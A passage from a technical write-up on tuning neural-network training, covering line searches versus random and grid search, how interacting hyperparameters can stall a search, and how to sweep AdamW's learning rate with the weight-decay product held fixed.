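Random search doesn't need a good starting point, and it still works when hyperparameters interact. However, it doesn't use the results of earlier runs to choose later ones, so it is slow to refine a configuration that is already good, especially when many hyperparameters matter. If the interactions are weak, another pass of a line search can refine it with far fewer runs. It is reasonable to start with a few dozen random runs and then do a line search from the best one.

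### Coordinate descent on language models

Wen and colleagues used coordinate descent for the optimizer comparisons in the earlier sections. For AdamW, they searched eight hyperparameters: learning rate, weight decay, warmup, batch size, the limit on gradient size, the two averaging constants and ε. They started near the settings that each optimizer's inventors published. They tuned one hyperparameter at a time, trying every value on a fixed list and accepting a new value only if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003. They kept cycling through the hyperparameters until no change met that threshold.

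Their example for AdamW shows three accepted changes:

| Step | Change | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Start | learning rate 0.008, weight decay 0.1, warmup 1,000 steps, batch of 256 sequences, gradient limit 1 | 3.298 |
| Round 1 | warmup to 2,000 steps | 3.282 |
| Round 2 | batch to 128 sequences | 3.263 |
| Best | gradient limit to 2 | 3.263 |

The total gain was 0.035, without any change to the learning rate or weight decay. This is more than AdamW's lead of 0.020 over Lion on the 130-million-parameter model, so a baseline with only those two hyperparameters tuned can still be weak. The last change shows no gain to three decimal places, so the threshold should have ruled it out. The paper gives the model size as 300 million parameters in one place and 130 million in another. The larger size fits better, because AdamW's best loss on the smaller model was 3.529.

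The threshold also lets the search stop while small gains remain. If eight hyperparameters don't interact and each could still lower the loss by just under 0.003, the final configuration is almost 0.024 worse than the best one. A shortfall that large is unlikely, but smaller ones could change the ranking of methods with similar losses.

Even a line search takes a lot of compute on larger models, so for the longer runs of their two larger models, Wen and colleagues searched only the hyperparameters they had found to be scaling-sensitive. For AdamW, this cut the number of lines from eight to four.

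#### Later uses

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) used a similar coordinate descent to study how to train on very little data. They stopped searching when no single step up or down in any hyperparameter gave a better model. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens, repeating the data several times. When they tuned only the learning rate and the number of repetitions, the largest model did worse than the one with 600 million parameters. When they also tuned the weight decay, the loss fell steadily as the models grew. The best weight decay for the two largest models was 3.2, about thirty times the usual 0.1.

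In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) added more safeguards. They tuned Adam, Lion, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo separately at batch sizes from 128,000 to 2 million tokens, training each model on about 1.7 billion tokens. Each line search over a learning rate covered half to twice the current value in steps of √2. They accepted a change only if it lowered the median loss over repeated runs by more than 0.002, with at least three repeats for gains below 0.006 and two for larger ones. In the experiments with weight decay, they also tested the next value above and below the current one for every hyperparameter after the last accepted change.

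With this tuning, SOAP was best at batch sizes up to 1 million tokens, by as much as 0.012. At 2 million, it came third, 0.021 behind Shampoo. An unfinished search is unlikely to explain a reversal that large, but the reversal between Muon and Shampoo is less certain. Muon beat Shampoo by 0.0035 at 512,000 tokens and lost to it by 0.0037 at 2 million, so missed gains on two hyperparameters could change either result.

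*Revisiting Multi-Object Tracking Baselines* also saves runs by dropping a hyperparameter from the search after two consecutive passes without an accepted change. The risk is that the best value of a dropped hyperparameter may shift later, when the others change.

### When one pass is enough

Let x and y be the distances of two hyperparameters from their best values, measured in doublings. Near the best configuration, the excess loss (the amount above the minimum) is roughly a bowl:

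L(x, y) = ½ (a·x² + 2c·x·y + b·y²)

Here a and b are the steepness of the bowl in each direction, and c is the strength of the interaction. A convenient measure of interaction is ρ, where

ρ² = c² / (a·b)

If ρ = 0, the best value of x is the same for every y. If ρ is close to 1 or −1, the bowl is long and narrow and runs diagonally across the grid.

Suppose the search starts with y at y₀ and varies x first. The loss is lowest where its slope in x is zero, so a·x + c·y₀ = 0, and the search picks

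x₁ = −(c/a) · y₀

With x fixed at x₁, the best y is

y₁ = −(c/b) · x₁ = ρ² · y₀

So one pass shrinks the error in y by a factor of ρ². Putting x₁ and y₁ into the formula for L gives the excess loss after one pass:

½ · b · y₀² · ρ² (1 − ρ²)

The next pass starts from ρ²·y₀ instead of y₀. Since the loss depends on the square of the distance, each further pass multiplies the excess loss by ρ⁴. The table shows this for a = b = 1 and y₀ = 2.

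| Interaction | After searching x | After one pass | After two passes | After three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.2 | 1.920 | 0.077 | 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| ρ = 0.8 | 0.720 | 0.461 | 0.189 | 0.077 |

When interaction is weak, one pass removes almost all the excess, so a second is hardly worth running. When interaction is strong, removing that much takes three passes.

AdamW's loss on a language model rose by about 0.015 · d² when its learning rate was d doublings from the best value. Suppose the hyperparameter y has the same steepness, so that b = 0.03, and starts two doublings from its best value. The excess loss after one pass is then 0.002 for ρ = 0.2 and 0.014 for ρ = 0.8. It is below 0.003, the threshold that Wen and colleagues used, only if ρ is less than about 0.23. If y starts only one doubling off, a ρ of up to about 0.53 is acceptable, so a good starting point can make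 up for a moderate interaction.

The result doesn't depend on the starting value of x, because the first line search replaces it. It therefore makes sense to start with the hyperparameter whose starting value is least certain and end with the one that is probably already close to its best value.

### How a line search fails

#### Stalling in a diagonal valley

The derivation assumes that the search can pick any value. If it has to choose from a list of fixed values, it may stop making progress before it reaches the best one. The example below uses invented losses and two hyperparameters, the learning rate and the scale of the initial weights relative to a default of 1. An optimizer like AdamW moves every weight by an amount that depends mainly on the learning rate, so if the weights are twice as large, the learning rate has to double to change them by the same proportion.

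| Initial scale | η = 0.001 | η = 0.002 | η = 0.004 | η = 0.008 | η = 0.016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.272 | 3.280 | 3.352 | 3.488 | 3.688 |
| 1 | 3.280 | 3.232 | 3.248 | 3.328 | 3.472 |
| 2 | 3.352 | 3.248 | 3.208 | 3.232 | 3.320 |
| 4 | 3.488 | 3.328 | 3.232 | 3.200 | 3.232 |
| 8 | 3.688 | 3.472 | 3.320 | 3.232 | 3.208 |

A line search that starts at the default scale of 1 picks a learning rate of 0.002, with a loss of 3.232. It then tries the other scales at that learning rate, which are all worse. Further passes change nothing, because changing either hyperparameter alone doesn't lower the loss. The best configuration in the table, with a loss of 3.200, is reached by doubling both hyperparameters twice.

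In this table, ρ is −0.875. For an initial scale of 1, the exact best learning rate is a quarter of a doubling above 0.002, but the nearest value on the list is 0.002. For a learning rate of 0.002, the exact best scale is a quarter of a doubling above 1, and the nearest value is again the current one. More generally, suppose both hyperparameters have equally steep curves and the best configuration is on the grid. A search that is n grid steps away then stalls if

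n · (1 − |ρ|) < ½

The search never stalls if |ρ| is below 0.5, but with ρ = 0.8 it can stall two steps from the best value. In the earlier example with y₀ = 2 and ρ = 0.8, a search limited to whole doublings would stall at an excess loss of 0.8 instead of reaching 0.461.

A finer grid helps somewhat, but it takes more runs, and progress along a narrow valley is still slow. It works better to change the variables being searched. In the table, the researcher could replace the learning rate with the ratio of the learning rate to the initial scale. The first line search, at a scale of 1, would give a best ratio of 0.002. The second would vary the scale at that ratio, so that the learning rate doubles whenever the scale does, and would give losses of 3.272, 3.232, 3.208, 3.200 and 3.208. The two searches find the best configuration in nine runs. The change of variables reduces ρ from −0.875 to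 0.25. Choi and colleagues similarly searched η/ε instead of η, and the learning rate and weight decay also need a change of variables.

#### Separate optima and bad starting points

Real losses may have several local minima across hyperparameter settings. For example, an optimizer might do well with a long warmup and a high learning rate, and also with a short warmup and a low one, but badly in between. A line search normally ends in whichever region it starts in, even if the other is better. Wen and colleagues accordingly describe their result as a "coordinate-wise local optimum" rather than the best configuration overall. The simplest check is to run a second search from a different starting configuration. With four hyperparameters and five values each, two one-pass searches take 34 runs, still far fewer than the 625 runs of a grid.

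A poor starting point can also make a line uninformative. On the 130-million-parameter model, AdamW failed at a learning rate of 0.032. A search that started there and varied the weight decay first would probably compare only failed runs. The learning rate is therefore usually the right hyperparameter to search first.

A reasonable starting value can still be far from the best one. Kim and colleagues found a best weight decay of 3.2, which is five doublings from the usual 0.1. A line search from 0.05 to 0.2 would have picked its highest value, and the researcher would have had to extend the range repeatedly. Dang and colleagues started each search with values transferred from another batch size by a scaling rule, but they found in their own experiments that no such rule works consistently. They therefore tried 32 values of weight decay, from 0 to 8.

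#### Noise mistaken for improvement

If five values of a hyperparameter are equally good and each gets one run, the current value has a one-in-five chance of having the lowest loss. A search that always takes the lowest loss would therefore switch to another value 80% of the time, with no real improvement. Requiring the loss to improve by a threshold before switching reduces these false changes, but how well this works depends on the spread between seeds. If the spread is normal with a standard deviation of 0.001, a threshold of 0.003 allows a false change on about 5% of such lines. With a standard deviation of 0.002, it allows one on about 35%.

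Moving between two equally good values is harmless, but the search then keeps the lucky loss as the one to beat. The current configuration wouldn't reach that loss again on average, so the search may reject real improvements and stop too early. Retraining the winner of each line with a new seed and using the median or mean, as Dang and colleagues did, largely solves this.

### A direct test of independent searches

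μP, short for Maximal Update Parametrization, is a set of rules that adjust a network's initial weights and learning rates to its width, so that hyperparameters tuned on a narrow network also suit a wide one. Blake, Eichenberg and colleagues (2024), in *u-μP*, tested how well line searches work under μP and under their own modified version, u-μP.

Under μP, the hyperparameters include the overall learning rate, the scale of the initial weights and several multipliers for parts of the network. Their best values depend on each other because the learning rate and the initial scale together set the relative size of an update. Under u-μP, all weights start with a typical size of 1, so the initial scale is no longer a hyperparameter. The remaining multipliers apply to operations inside the network instead of to individual weight matrices. Blake and colleagues chose these multipliers to make their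 best values depend on each other as little as possible.

#### Measuring the interaction

They trained small language models, with four layers and a width of 256, on grids for every pair of hyperparameters, holding the others fixed. They then calculated a transfer error for each pair:

1. Find the best configuration on the grid. Call its values f* for the first hyperparameter and t* for the second.
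2. For every other value f of the first hyperparameter, find the best value t of the second.
3. Combine this t with f*, and subtract the loss at (f*, t*) from the resulting loss.
4. Average these differences over all the values f.

In the invented table above, with the initial scale as the first hyperparameter and the learning rate as the second, f* is 4 and t* is 0.008. The best learning rates for the other scales are 0.001, 0.002, 0.004 and 0.016. At a scale of 4, these learning rates give losses that are 0.288, 0.128, 0.032 and 0.032 above the minimum, so the transfer error is their mean, 0.12.

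The average transfer error over all pairs was 0.03 under μP and 0.005 under u-μP, so tuning one hyperparameter while another is at the wrong value typically increases the loss six times as much under μP. Weaker interaction may not explain the whole difference. In the bowl model, a first value that is y₀ from the best adds ½ · b · y₀² · ρ² to the transfer error, which depends on the steepness b as well as on ρ. A flatter loss surface would therefore also give a smaller transfer error, as Blake and colleagues acknowledge. For someone choosing a search method, the size of the increase in loss matters more than its cause.

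#### Searching with one line at a time

They then compared two ways of tuning all the hyperparameters of each scheme. One was a random search with 339 runs. The other, which they call independent search, had three phases:

- a line search over the learning rate, with the other hyperparameters at their defaults (9 runs);
- a line search over each of the other hyperparameters, all in parallel (330 runs);
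- a combination of the best values from those lines (6 runs).

Blake and colleagues used 330 runs, about ten times as many as the line searches needed, to make the comparison with random search fair.

Under u-μP, the nine learning-rate runs were enough to get close to the best loss. Tuning the learning rate alone was not enough under μP, where combining the best values from the separate line searches sharply increased the loss.

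In the bowl model, values that are good individually can combine badly. Suppose five hyperparameters are all off by the same amount, with ρ = 0.5 between every pair. Each separate line search corrects for the errors in the other four, so the five corrections overshoot when combined, and the excess loss becomes (4 · 0.5)² = 4 times what it was at the start. A sequential line search can't increase the loss this way, because each line starts from the configuration that the previous one left and keeps the current value if nothing is better. The failure under μP is therefore evidence against searching in parallel and combining the results, but it doesn't show that a sequential search would have failed.

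The experiments under u-μP kept weight decay fixed, so they provide no evidence about its interaction with the learning rate. The success of the nine runs depended on good defaults. When Blake and colleagues prepared to train models of 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, they repeated the independent search on a larger test model with different data. This time a second hyperparameter, the balance between two kinds of layer, mattered, and its best value was a quarter of the default. The results on the first test model were so noisy that the best values became clear only after they doubled its width.

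### One line against a two-dimensional fit

A line search can replace a fuller search in a comparison of training methods if both lead to the same conclusion. Xin tested this in the study of scaled weight decay for Muon. At the smallest model size, Xin searched a grid of three learning rates and a range of decay products in steps of two, and extended the grid wherever the best fitted value was at the edge. This took 39 runs in total for the two methods. For each method, Xin fitted a two-dimensional bowl to all the results, and also fitted a curve to only the runs at the middle learning rate.

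| | Two-dimensional fit | One line |
|---|---|---|
| Best multiplier for the decay product, constant decay | 0.186 | 0.192 |
| Best multiplier for the decay product, scaled decay | 0.260 | 0.269 |
| Tuned gap (bits per byte) | 0.0026 | 0.0036 |
| Share of the untuned gap that survives | 7.4% | 10.3% |

The line search found almost the same decay products as the grid, and it was enough to show, as the grid did, that about 90% of the gain was a tuning gap. But it makes the remaining advantage of scaled decay look more than a third larger than the grid does. The difference between the two estimates, 0.0010, is about the same as the noise that Xin reports between seeds.

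That difference matters for the claim that the advantage grows with model size, because Xin searched only one line at the two larger sizes. At the smallest size, using a grid instead of a line changed the tuned gap by two thirds as much as the gap grew across the three sizes. Testing one or two more learning rates at the largest size would show whether the gap still grows with model size.

The agreement is also partly due to the choice of axes. Xin's line search varied the decay product instead of the weight decay, and the decay product probably interacts less with the learning rate.

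### Checking whether the search was good enough

After one pass, a researcher can test the result with a few more runs. The first step is to retrain the chosen configuration with one or two new seeds and use the average loss as the one to beat.

The next step is to run some configurations off the searched lines. Kim and colleagues and Dang and colleagues checked one step up and down in each hyperparameter, which can't detect a diagonal valley. In the stalled example, all four of these neighbours are worse than the chosen configuration, so that configuration would pass the check. Changing two hyperparameters together does detect the valley, since doubling both gives 3.208, which is better than the chosen configuration's 3.232.

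The same run also gives an estimate of the interaction. If both hyperparameters move by one step, then

c ≈ L(both changed) − L(first changed) − L(second changed) + L(neither changed)

In the example, c is 3.208 − 3.248 − 3.248 + 3.232 = −0.056. The three runs along the learning-rate line give the steepness in the same way:

a ≈ L(one step up) − 2 · L(no change) + L(one step down)

This is 3.248 − 2 · 3.232 + 3.280 = 0.064. The steepness for the initial scale is also 0.064, so ρ is −0.056/0.064 = −0.875. A magnitude that high means the search has probably stalled.

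The estimate of c combines four runs, so its standard deviation is twice that of a single run. If the interaction is too weak to see above the noise, changing both hyperparameters by two steps instead of one makes the signal four times as large, as long as none of the runs fails. Testing every pair takes many runs when there are many hyperparameters, so the pairs that include the learning rate are a sensible place to start. Two runs per pair cover both directions a valley can take, if the first raises both values and the second raises one and lowers the other.

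A second pass then starts from the best configuration so far. Its expected gain depends on how the hyperparameters interact, but the pass is informative even if it finds no improvement. With three hyperparameters and five values each, the first pass takes 13 runs, two new seeds take 2, the runs off the search lines for the two pairs that include the learning rate take 4, and the second pass takes 12. The total is 31 runs, about a quarter of the 125 in a full grid.

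The researcher should compare any improvement from these checks with the noise between seeds, since an improvement smaller than the noise may not be real, and with the gap between the methods. If the new method leads by 0.005 and a second pass lowers the baseline's loss by 0.004, the first pass was not good enough to support the claim, even if 0.004 seems small next to the total loss.

Both methods should go through the same checks. A line search gets closer to the best configuration for a method whose hyperparameters hardly interact, so a method with strong interactions will look worse than it is. If only two hyperparameters interact strongly and no change of variables removes the interaction, the researcher can search those two on a grid and the rest one at a time. With four hyperparameters and five values each, that takes 33 runs instead of 625.

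## Searching learning rate and weight decay in sequence

Learning rate and weight decay often interact strongly, but a change of variables can remove most of the interaction and make a line search safe. The right change depends on where weight decay enters the update rule, which differs between SGD, Adam and AdamW. AdamW itself has two versions that need different searches.

### Where weight decay enters the update

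The older method adds an L2 penalty to the loss, equal to ½ · λ · w² for each weight w. This adds λ · w to the weight's gradient g, so a step of plain SGD becomes

w_{t+1} = w_t − η · (g_t + λ · w_t) = (1 − η · λ) · w_t − η · g_t

Each step removes a fraction η · λ of the weight, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. If training goes best when that fraction is one in 100,000, whatever the learning rate, the best λ is 0.0001 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.0002 at 0.05. On a grid of log η against log λ, the good configurations then lie along a diagonal.

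Adam with an L2 penalty also adds λ · w to the gradient, but then divides the result by √v, the typical size of that weight's gradients. Each step, the penalty therefore shrinks a weight by a fraction of roughly η · λ / √v. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.0001, a weight whose √v is 0.1 shrinks by one millionth per step, while a weight whose √v is 0.001 shrinks by one ten-thousandth. The weights with the largest gradients shrink least, and no choice of λ changes that.

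In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) introduced AdamW to solve this problem. AdamW leaves the penalty out of the gradient and shrinks every weight by the same fraction in a separate term. They called this decoupling and made the same change to SGD. They also argued that the L2 penalty's weakness in Adam was a major reason Adam did worse than SGD on image tasks, whereas Choi and colleagues identified the untuned ε as a cause.

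To see how learning rate and weight decay interact, Loshchilov and Hutter trained an image classifier with 11.6 million parameters on CIFAR-10, using a grid of values for both hyperparameters with each of four optimizers. They plotted test error as heatmaps and circled the ten best configurations in each.

| Optimizer | Shape of the good region | Effect of the decay |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, L2 penalty | diagonal | helps |
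| SGD, decoupled | closer to aligned with the axes | helps |
| Adam, L2 penalty | diagonal | about the same as no penalty |
| AdamW | closer to aligned with the axes | helps, to about SGD's level |

At one end of the diagonal for SGD with an L2 penalty, changing either hyperparameter alone made the result worse, but changing both could improve it, so a line search would stall there as described in the previous section. With decoupled decay, a search over λ alone found a good value (0.00025) even at a badly chosen learning rate.

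In another experiment, they fixed the learning rate at 0.001, without tuning it for either optimizer, and trained for much longer. AdamW did better than Adam even though Adam had the larger tuning budget, with 12 settings of the L2 penalty compared to 7 settings of weight decay for AdamW.

### The two versions of AdamW

Most people who use AdamW do not use the rule that Loshchilov and Hutter tested. Schaipp (2024), in *How to jointly tune learning rate and weight decay for AdamW*, compares their rule with the one in PyTorch. Let η be the peak learning rate and s_t the schedule's multiplier at step t, which is 1 at the peak. The two rules are:

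- original: w_{t+1} = (1 − s_t · λ) · w_t − s_t · η · m_t / (√v_t + ε)
- PyTorch: w_{t+1} = (1 − s_t · η · λ) · w_t − s_t · η · m_t / (√v_t + ε)

In the original rule, the fraction of each weight removed per step depends on λ and the schedule but not on η. In PyTorch's rule, the fraction is the decay product, ηλ, times the schedule. Optax, a library for JAX, uses PyTorch's rule.

For a single run, the choice of rule doesn't matter, because the original rule with a weight decay of η · λ gives the same updates as PyTorch's rule with λ. For example, a PyTorch weight decay of 0.1 at a learning rate of 0.004 equals an original weight decay of 0.0004, so anyone copying a value from a paper needs to know which rule the paper used. The choice matters more during a search, because raising η from 0.001 to 0.004 with λ fixed leaves the decay unchanged under the original rule but quadruples it under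 PyTorch's.

Schaipp tested both rules on a small regression problem with 200 examples and 1,000 weights. The data alone can't determine that many weights, so weight decay affects the validation loss. Schaipp trained on a grid of learning rates and weight decays for 50 passes through the data and averaged the results over five seeds. The region of good settings was roughly a rectangle aligned with the axes under the original rule and a diagonal under PyTorch's rule.

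Schaipp then compared two ways of sweeping the learning rate under PyTorch's rule. One kept λ at 0.01, and the other kept ηλ constant, so that doubling η halved λ. The second gave a much wider valley in the plot of loss against learning rate, almost the same as under the original rule. A wide valley helps when there are only a few runs, because a coarse sweep is more likely to land in it. The result was similar with a decreasing learning rate.

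This is a very simple problem, chosen to make the effect easy to see. Schaipp also reports good results from the second kind of sweep on an ImageNet classifier, but gives no numbers. The case for using this sweep on large networks rests mainly on the following argument about what weight decay does in a long run.

### Why the product matters in long runs

Many networks use normalization, which rescales a layer's output to a standard size. If normalization directly follows a layer, doubling all the layer's weights doesn't change what the network computes. Only the direction of the weights matters, so the useful measure of how fast the layer learns is the angle its weights turn through at each training step.

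Treat the layer's weights as a vector of length n, and let each update have length η · u. The update is roughly at right angles to the weights, because moving along them would not change the loss. By Pythagoras, and ignoring terms in (ηλ)², one step changes the squared length to

n² − 2 · ηλ · n² + η² · u²

The second term is the shrinkage from weight decay and the third is the growth from the update. They balance when

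n = u · √(η / 2λ)

and at that length the weights turn by the following angle per step, in radians:

η · u / n = √(2 · ηλ)

The angle doesn't depend on the update's length u, and it depends on η and λ only through their product. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the angle is 0.014 radians, or about 0.8 degrees. Doubling η and halving λ makes the weights twice as long but leaves the angle the same. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi examined this balance in *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023), which Xin cites for the role of the product.

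*Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) supports part of the argument by reporting that under AdamW the size of each weight matrix scales as √(η/λ), as the formula for n predicts.

The argument is limited because the balance takes time to develop. The squared length approaches its final value with a time constant of 1/(2ηλ) steps, which is 5,000 steps when ηλ is 0.0001. After 2,000 steps, two thirds of the initial difference remains, and the angle still depends on η and on the initial size of the weights. Towards the end of a run, the learning rate falls and the time constant grows, so the weights can't keep up with the new balance.

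The argument also assumes that the length of the weights doesn't matter. Language models usually normalize the input of each block of layers, not the output of each matrix, so doubling the last matrix in a block doubles what that block contributes. For such layers, the ratio η/λ can affect the loss as well as the product ηλ. Embeddings and other weights without normalization are also exceptions, and the smallest groups of parameters often have no weight decay. The loss of a real network should therefore depend mostly on η and ηλ, but some interaction is likely to remain.

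### Sweeping the learning rate with the product fixed

Let x be the distance of η from its best value and z the distance of ηλ from its best value, both in doublings. Suppose the loss separates in these two variables, so that near the best configuration the excess loss is

L = ½ (A · x² + B · z²)

where A and B are the steepness in each direction. Most software takes η and λ as inputs, not η and ηλ. If y is the distance of λ from its best value, then z = x + y, and

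L = ½ ((A + B) · x² + 2B · x · y + B · y²)

This is the bowl from the previous section with a = A + B, b = B and c = B, so the interaction between η and λ is

ρ² = c² / (a · b) = B / (A + B)

If the loss is equally sensitive to η and to the product, ρ² is 0.5. If it is four times as sensitive to the product, ρ² is 0.8. The interaction is weak only if the loss barely depends on the product, and in that case tuning λ gains little.

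The remedy is to sweep η with ηλ fixed, adjusting λ at each value of η, and then to sweep λ with η fixed. The first sweep doesn't change z, so its lowest loss is at x = 0, the best learning rate. The second sweep keeps x at 0, and its lowest loss is at z = 0. One pass of both sweeps reaches the best configuration from any starting point. The sweeps also work in the opposite order, as long as the learning-rate sweep keeps ηλ fixed.

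The table compares this with an ordinary line search. The losses use the formula with ½A = 0.005 and ½B = 0.01. The loss therefore rises by 0.015 · d² when η is d doublings off and λ is fixed, as in the AdamW runs by Wen and colleagues, but the split between A and B is invented. The best configuration is η = 0.004 and λ = 0.025, with a loss of 3.200. Both searches start at η = 0.002 and λ = 0.1.

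| Run | Ordinary: η | λ | Loss | Product fixed: η | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 3.220 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 3.230 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 3.215 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 3.215 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.1 | 3.240 | 0.004 | 0.05 | 3.210 |
| 4 | 0.008 | 0.1 | 3.295 | 0.008 | 0.025 | 3.215 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.1 | 3.380 | 0.016 | 0.0125 | 3.230 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.0125 | 3.245 | 0.004 | 0.0125 | 3.210 |
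| 7 | 0.002 | 0.025 | 3.215 | 0.004 | 0.025 | 3.200 |
| 8 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 3.205 | 0.004 | 0.1 | 3.240 |
| 9 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 3.245 | 0.004 | 0.2 | 3.290 |

Runs 1 to 5 sweep the learning rate, and runs 6 to 9 sweep the weight decay, reusing one earlier run. The ordinary search ends at η = 0.002 and λ = 0.05 with a loss of 3.205, and a second pass doesn't change this result. The other search also uses nine runs but finds the best configuration, whose loss is 0.005 lower. That gap is small, but some of the differences between well-tuned optimizers are no larger.

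Fixing the product also reduces the loss added by a coarse grid. In this example, the loss rises by 0.005 · d² along the learning-rate sweep instead of 0.015 · d². If the learning rates are a factor of ten apart, the worst-case increase in loss from missing the best value falls from 0.041 to 0.014.

With the original AdamW rule, an ordinary sweep over η already keeps the decay per step fixed. SGD with an L2 penalty needs the same adjustment as PyTorch's AdamW. Muon has two learning rates, one for the weights it updates and one for the weights that AdamW updates, and its software may apply the same λ to both groups. Adjusting λ to match Muon's learning rate then also changes the decay of the AdamW group, so each group needs its own λ.

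The baseline and the new method should get the same kind of sweep. If the new optimizer's code follows the original AdamW rule and the baseline's follows PyTorch's, sweeping η at a fixed λ will find a better configuration for the new optimizer than for the baseline, even though both get the same number of runs.

### The joint search for MAI-Base-2

Microsoft AI used the same two variables for MAI-Base-2, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, but searched them together. According to Xin, its developers trained smaller models on a grid of learning rates and decay products because the good configurations lie on a narrow diagonal when the axes are learning rate and weight decay. They fitted a two-dimensional quadratic to the losses and took its lowest point as the best configuration. From the results at several sizes, they fitted the rule that Xin used to choose a shared setting. The rule depends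 on model size and the number of training tokens per active parameter.

The developers also gave smaller models a smaller share of each data source, so that every model repeated a given source the same number of times. Small models need less data, so with the full corpus they could have trained without repeating any text, while large models would have had to repeat some sources. Weight decay matters more when data repeats, so a search on the small models would then have chosen too little weight decay for the large ones.

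The quadratic has the form

L = c₀ + c₁ · x + c₂ · z + ½A · x² + ½B · z² + C · x · z

where x and z now measure doublings of η and ηλ from the middle of the grid. The last coefficient, C, measures the interaction that remains after the change of variables. If it is close to zero, one pass of the line search would have been enough. If it isn't, the fit still finds the lowest point, which a single pass would miss.

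The quadratic has six coefficients, so fitting it takes at least six runs, and more to average out noise. A grid of three learning rates and five products of learning rate and weight decay takes 15 runs, compared with 7 for the two line searches. Failed runs don't follow a quadratic, so including them would pull the fitted optimum towards low learning rates.

Xin's one-line and two-dimensional fits gave almost the same decay products, which suggests that the remaining interaction was weak. This supports searching in sequence, but only for Muon on models with 1.9 million active parameters. If a team has the compute for 15 runs per method, the joint fit is safer because it tests whether the interaction is weak, which a sequential search assumes.

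### How the best weight decay changes with scale

A team that can't search at full size has to predict the best decay. One way to think about this is that a weight forgets old updates at a rate of ηλ per step, so it holds a running average of roughly the last 1/(ηλ) steps. With η = 0.004 and λ = 0.1, that is 2,500 steps. If each step uses 400,000 tokens, the average covers a billion tokens, or a tenth of a run on 10 billion tokens. In general, the fraction is

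τ = B / (ηλ · D)

where B is now the number of tokens per batch and D the number in the whole run. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, call this the AdamW timescale, and cite earlier work suggesting that the best τ is the same for every set-up. Wang and Aitchison had derived rules for scaling AdamW's weight decay in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size* (2024).

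If the best τ is constant, λ should double when the batch size doubles and halve when the run is twice as long. Bergsma and colleagues confirmed the first prediction for a fixed model and dataset size. But the best τ changed as models and datasets grew, following a power law in the number of tokens per parameter. They use this power law to predict λ before a large run.

Loshchilov and Hutter found that the best weight decay gets smaller as the number of updates grows, and the longest runs by Semenov and colleagues also suggest this. If τ should stay constant and the tuning runs are a tenth of the full length, the selected λ is ten times too large for the full run.

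Making the network wider requires another correction. *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* found that the largest amount by which a matrix stretches its input grows as √(η/λ) · d^0.75, where d is the width. Under the μP rules, η for these matrices falls as 1/d. To keep the stretching constant, λ has to grow as √d:

√(d^(−1) / d^(0.5)) · d^0.75 = d^(−0.75) · d^0.75 = 1

If the width quadruples, η falls to a quarter, λ doubles and the product falls by half. So even the best product changes with width and can't be copied from a small model to a large one. The paper tested the rule on language models and reports that it made a new search at each width unnecessary.

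Errors in predicted values can still affect a comparison. Xin fitted the best decay products at the two smaller sizes and used them to predict the values at the largest. The prediction was 1.3 times too high for constant decay and 1.5 times too high for scaled decay. Using the predicted values would have raised the loss by 0.0014 bits per byte for constant decay and 0.0020 for scaled decay. The gap between the methods was 0.0051 when both were tuned. It would have been 0.0045 if both had used predicted values, because the errors partly cancel, and 0.0065 if only the new method had been tuned at full size. Predicting the baseline's settings while searching for the new method's is therefore the worst combination, because it inflates the new method's advantage.

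### Weight decay and the learning-rate schedule

The best schedule may depend on weight decay. Naganuma, Agarwala and colleagues (2026), in *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?*, searched for good schedules on two small tasks, image classification with 1,000 training steps and language modelling with 1,600. They used AdamW and a family of schedules with a warmup and a decreasing curve through two adjustable points. For each of four weight decays, they tried hundreds or thousands of random schedule shapes at 16 learning rates each, then retrained the most promising with 100 seeds.

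In both tasks, the best schedules kept the learning rate high for longer when weight decay was stronger. To check that the difference mattered, the researchers ran each of these best schedules with the other weight decays. The table gives the language model's perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. It omits the largest weight decay, 0.1, because training failed with it.

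| Schedule chosen with | Run with λ = 0 | Run with λ = 0.001 | Run with λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 26.75 | 29.20 | 122.39 |
| λ = 0.001 | 27.08 | 27.05 | 101.69 |
| λ = 0.01 | 27.80 | 27.61 | 69.48 |

At a weight decay of 0.001, the learning rate schedule chosen without weight decay gave a loss about 0.08 higher than the schedule chosen for 0.001. That gap is larger than the differences between most tuned optimizers. The effect was larger at a weight decay of 0.01, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary training because all the models trained with that value were poor.

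Naganuma and colleagues scored the schedules on training data, where weight decay should only hurt, and their networks and runs were very small. It is still unclear how strong the effect is in long runs, where a moderate weight decay lowers the loss on new text. However, Xin's unexplained result under a schedule that stays flat for most of the run agrees with theirs.

Changing the schedule partway through a search can therefore invalidate the values already chosen. Suppose a team tunes ηλ with a cosine schedule that ends at a tenth of the peak, where the average learning rate is about 0.55 of the peak. It then switches to a schedule that stays at the peak for 90% of the run, where the average is about 0.95. With the same η and λ, the total decay is about 1.7 times as large.

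Dividing λ by 1.7 would restore the total decay, but Xin's result suggests that matching it doesn't reliably find the best value. It is better to choose the schedule first and repeat both sweeps if the schedule changes. Naganuma and colleagues likewise recommend retuning the learning rate for every new family of schedules. They found that the peak learning rate mattered far more than the schedule's shape, as long as the schedule had a warmup and a decrease.

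Some newer methods also vary the weight decay during the run. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Paquette, 2026) proposes letting the optimizer's memory grow during training, and reports that scheduling the weight decay in this way can bring significant gains on its own. ADANA, an optimizer built on this idea, needed up to 40% less compute than a tuned AdamW on models of 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters. For such methods, ηλ is a curve, but the two sweeps can still work if the shape of the curve stays fixed and the second sweep multiplies the whole curve by a constant.

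### When the sequence can mislead

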